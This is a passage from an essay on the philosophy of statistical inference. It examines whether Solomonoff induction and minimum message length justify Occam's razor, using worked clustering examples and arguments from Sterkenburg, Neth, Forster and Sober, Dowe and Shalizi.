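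The proof of reliability does not need a preference for simplicity. The earlier limit on the total loss of a weighted average, $-\log_2 W$ bits where $W$ is the prior weight of the truth, holds for any countable list of hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster lists ten mixtures with one to ten clusters and favors more clusters, giving them weights of 1/55, 2/55 and so on up to 10/55. If the two-cluster mixture is true, the total loss is at most $\log_2 27.5\approx4.8$ bits. A forecaster who halves the weight with each extra cluster loses at most about 2 bits. Both forecasters converge, and the preference for fewer clusters reduces the loss by at most a few bits if there are few clusters.

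Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds that even the link between short programs and high probability depends on how we present the theory. Solomonoff's machine reads the tosses of a fair coin as its program, so shorter programs are more probable. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, a program of 50 heads has a probability of about 0.005, while a program of ten tails has a probability of one in ten billion. Yet with suitable universal machines, the biased coin gives exactly the same collection of priors as the fair one.

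*Algorithmic Information Theory* lists Occam's razor, Bayes's rule and universal machines among the ideas on which algorithmic probability is based. Describing Occam's razor as a basis of the theory is more accurate than describing it as a result.

In 2016 Sterkenburg thought the theory might still have a more modest justification. If every forecasting method that people can devise is effective, Solomonoff's forecaster might eventually do as well as any of them. His 2026 chapter concludes that this justification also fails, because Solomonoff's forecaster is not itself a method that people can use.

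### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's theory object that its prior depends on the machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually reply that different machines' forecasts almost surely converge as data accumulate, and that we can approximate the prior. Neth argues that these two replies do not work together.

The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Any forecasting program that gives a probability for the next binary digit can be used to build a sequence. Each digit in the sequence is the one to which the program gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this sequence, but the program never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half. So for every forecasting program, there is a computable pattern that it can never learn.

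One approximation to Solomonoff's prior may give zero probability to a pattern that has positive probability under another, and the theorem that guarantees their forecasts will converge then no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two approximations then assigns positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. We could accept only approximations that give positive probability to the same patterns, but they would all exclude some computable patterns, and a universal prior was supposed to exclude none.

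Someone might reply that the approximation is only a calculating tool and that their real beliefs follow the ideal prior, but Neth doubts that a person or a machine can hold a prior that nothing physical can compute.

Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that MML and MDL can be viewed as computable approximations to Solomonoff's induction. If so, the dilemma applies to them, and clustering is an example. Given the skewed waiting times, a program that uses normal components adds more and more of them as the data grow, while a program whose components have the right shape reports one cluster. The two programs' forecasts grow more alike, so their disagreement is milder than the one Neth describes, but their cluster counts move further apart.

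Sterkenburg gives another reason to doubt that approximating Solomonoff's induction justifies a method. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. So calling MML an approximation does not distinguish it from its rivals, including bad ones.

Sterkenburg also discusses a 2025 paper in which Chris Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a neural network at random. The resulting functions were far more often ones with short descriptions, as measured by a common compression method. They suggested that this bias could help explain why these networks generalise well, if real data are simple in the same way. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but thinks Solomonoff's theory adds nothing to it, because the network has one particular bias and the useful question is which data suit it. In MML clustering, the corresponding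 bias comes from the assumed shape of the components and ranges of their parameters.

### Prior knowledge and falling probabilities

Wallace and Dowe accept that choosing a machine means choosing a prior, and they regard this choice as the place to include prior knowledge. Solomonoff came to a similar view. According to Sterkenburg, he long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but in his later writings he accepted the choice as inevitable and subjective prior information.

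This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, as the example of the zoologist who remembers last year's seven populations shows. But if we accept it, we can't expect the theory of computation to show that fewer clusters are more probable. People who accept the prior then have reason to believe the shortest message, but anyone else can ask for a defence of the prior.

A second reply is an attempt to derive a preference for simplicity from the laws of probability alone. There are infinitely many possible numbers of clusters, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so the probabilities must tend to zero however we list the numbers. For example, at most 100 numbers can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, so every number beyond some point must have a probability below 1 per cent.

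The reasoning is valid, but it does not establish where the decline begins or which numbers are most probable. Suppose the probability of $K$ clusters is $2^{-K}$. Swap the probabilities of 1 and 1,000, so that 1,000 clusters have probability one half and one cluster has almost none. The probabilities still tend to zero along the list, because rearranging finitely many terms cannot change a limit. A researcher who compares two clusters with seven is comparing terms near the start of the list, where the argument imposes no order.

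A better argument does not assume that simple hypotheses are more probable to begin with. Wallace and Boulton gave every number of classes from 1 to 100 the same probability, and their message still penalised extra classes. In the table above, stating a two-cluster mixture takes 20 bits, so the probability given to "two clusters" is in effect divided among about a million distinguishable mixtures. The same probability given to "seven clusters" is divided among about a billion billion. Most of these mixtures fit the data badly, so the average seven-cluster mixture predicts the data less well than the average two-cluster mixture, unless the best seven-cluster mixtures fit much better.

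On this argument, the seven-cluster family is penalized because it can fit many kinds of data, and the penalty applies whether or not the world is simple. The size of the penalty depends on how widely we spread the probability, which again depends on prior knowledge.

### Forster and Sober's challenge

Forster and Sober thought the razor needed a different foundation and based it on AIC, which uses no prior. They argued that the reason to choose a simpler family is to predict new data accurately, and concluded that if a non-Bayesian method best explains the value of simplicity, the best philosophy of science is not Bayesian. Dowe and colleagues use the same form of argument to reach the opposite conclusion, because MML performed better than AIC in every test they tried.

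One of their tests resembles clustering. A quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, either over the whole range or with a gap in the middle. Even if there is no gap, the largest empty space between neighbouring points in a sample of $N$ is about $(\ln N)/N$ wide, or 0.0069 for 1,000 points. Assuming a gap of this width raises the log-likelihood by about 6.9 nits. AIC's penalty is 1 nit for each edge of the gap, or 2 in total, so it infers a gap that is not there. MML's penalty is about $\ln N$ nits for each edge, because the data determine the edges very precisely, so it does not infer a gap until the empty space is about twice as wide.

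By the same reasoning, BIC's total penalty for the two edges is $\ln N$, about equal to the typical gain. When there is no real gap, the largest space exceeds this threshold in about 63 per cent of samples, whatever their size. It exceeds MML's threshold in only about one in 1,000 such samples when each has 1,000 points. Wrongly believing in a gap is also serious for prediction, because it means giving zero probability to readings that will later fall there.

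This is good evidence for a strict penalty on extra groups, but weaker evidence for the conclusion about Bayesianism. A non-Bayesian who worked out how large chance gaps usually are, and so set a penalty of $\ln N$ per edge, would make the same choices. The other tests also compare MML mostly with AIC, which has the weakest penalty of the common criteria.

Forster's deeper objection was that no fitted curve is ever exactly true, so it is wiser to aim for accurate predictions than for probable truth. Dowe and colleagues reply that MML gives each estimate only as much precision as the data warrant, so scientists can believe that the estimate is approximately true.

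The reply works for a mean or a standard deviation, but a number of clusters is either right or wrong. For example, Kasarapu and Allison's one-component distributions were the better estimates of a two-component distribution. Someone could reasonably believe that such an estimate is approximately true and still doubt that there is only one cluster.

### Shalizi's criticism of compression

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* equates learning with finding regularity, and concludes that the more we can compress data, the more we have learned about them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is sceptical of such foundations. In his notebook page *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, he treats Occam's razor as a property of methods, not of theories. On this view, we need to explain why choosing the simplest theory that fits should lead to the truth better than choosing,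 for example, the one whose statement contains the fewest letters "e".

He considers theorems showing that a rule with a short description, if it fits the data, will probably also work on new cases, and argues that the proofs do not really depend on shortness. Suppose a rule for telling male skulls from female ones classifies 100 skulls correctly. A rule that errs on at least 10 per cent of skulls would do this with a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. If we try 1,000 rules, the chance that at least one rule this bad classifies all 100 correctly is at most 1,000 times as large, about 2.7 per cent.

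The calculation uses the number of rules, not their length. Each rule could be a program of a million digits, provided that we chose all 1,000 before seeing the skulls. Ten bits would then be enough to name any of them, so each would have a short description in that code. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, so we have fewer chances to find a good fit by luck.

This criticism removes one reason for trusting short messages, but another remains. By the inequality behind Barron and Cover's theorem, a code agreed beforehand has a chance of at most $e^{-s}$ of beating the ideal code for the true distribution by $s$ nits or more, whatever hypotheses the code favours. In the example with groups five standard deviations apart, the best single normal distribution needs about 149 nits for the readings alone, while the whole two-class message takes 131.9. If a single normal distribution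 had generated the data, the chance of so large a saving would be at most $e^{-17}$, or one in 24 million. People with very different priors can accept that as evidence against one cluster.

The gerrymandered language does not produce evidence of this kind. Its seven-cluster message takes 171 bits, one more than the two-cluster mixture needs for the data alone. It is 20 bits shorter than the two-cluster message only because stating the two-cluster mixture takes 21 bits in this language.

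The guarantee also does not apply when the shorter message has fewer clusters. When the data came from two groups three standard deviations apart, the one-cluster message was still 8.4 nits shorter. Widening the prior increases this difference without any new data. If the range allowed for each mean were 1,000 times as wide, the odds in favour of one cluster would rise by a factor of 1,000. A wider range makes it harder for a second cluster to shorten the message, so a second cluster that still shortens it has stronger support.

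If a zoologist's message is much shorter with two clusters than with one, the zoologist therefore has strong evidence against a single normal cluster. If the message is shorter with one, the measurements do not justify a second cluster under this code. How confident the zoologist can be that there is only one depends on how probable a second group close to the first was before anyone measured a skull.
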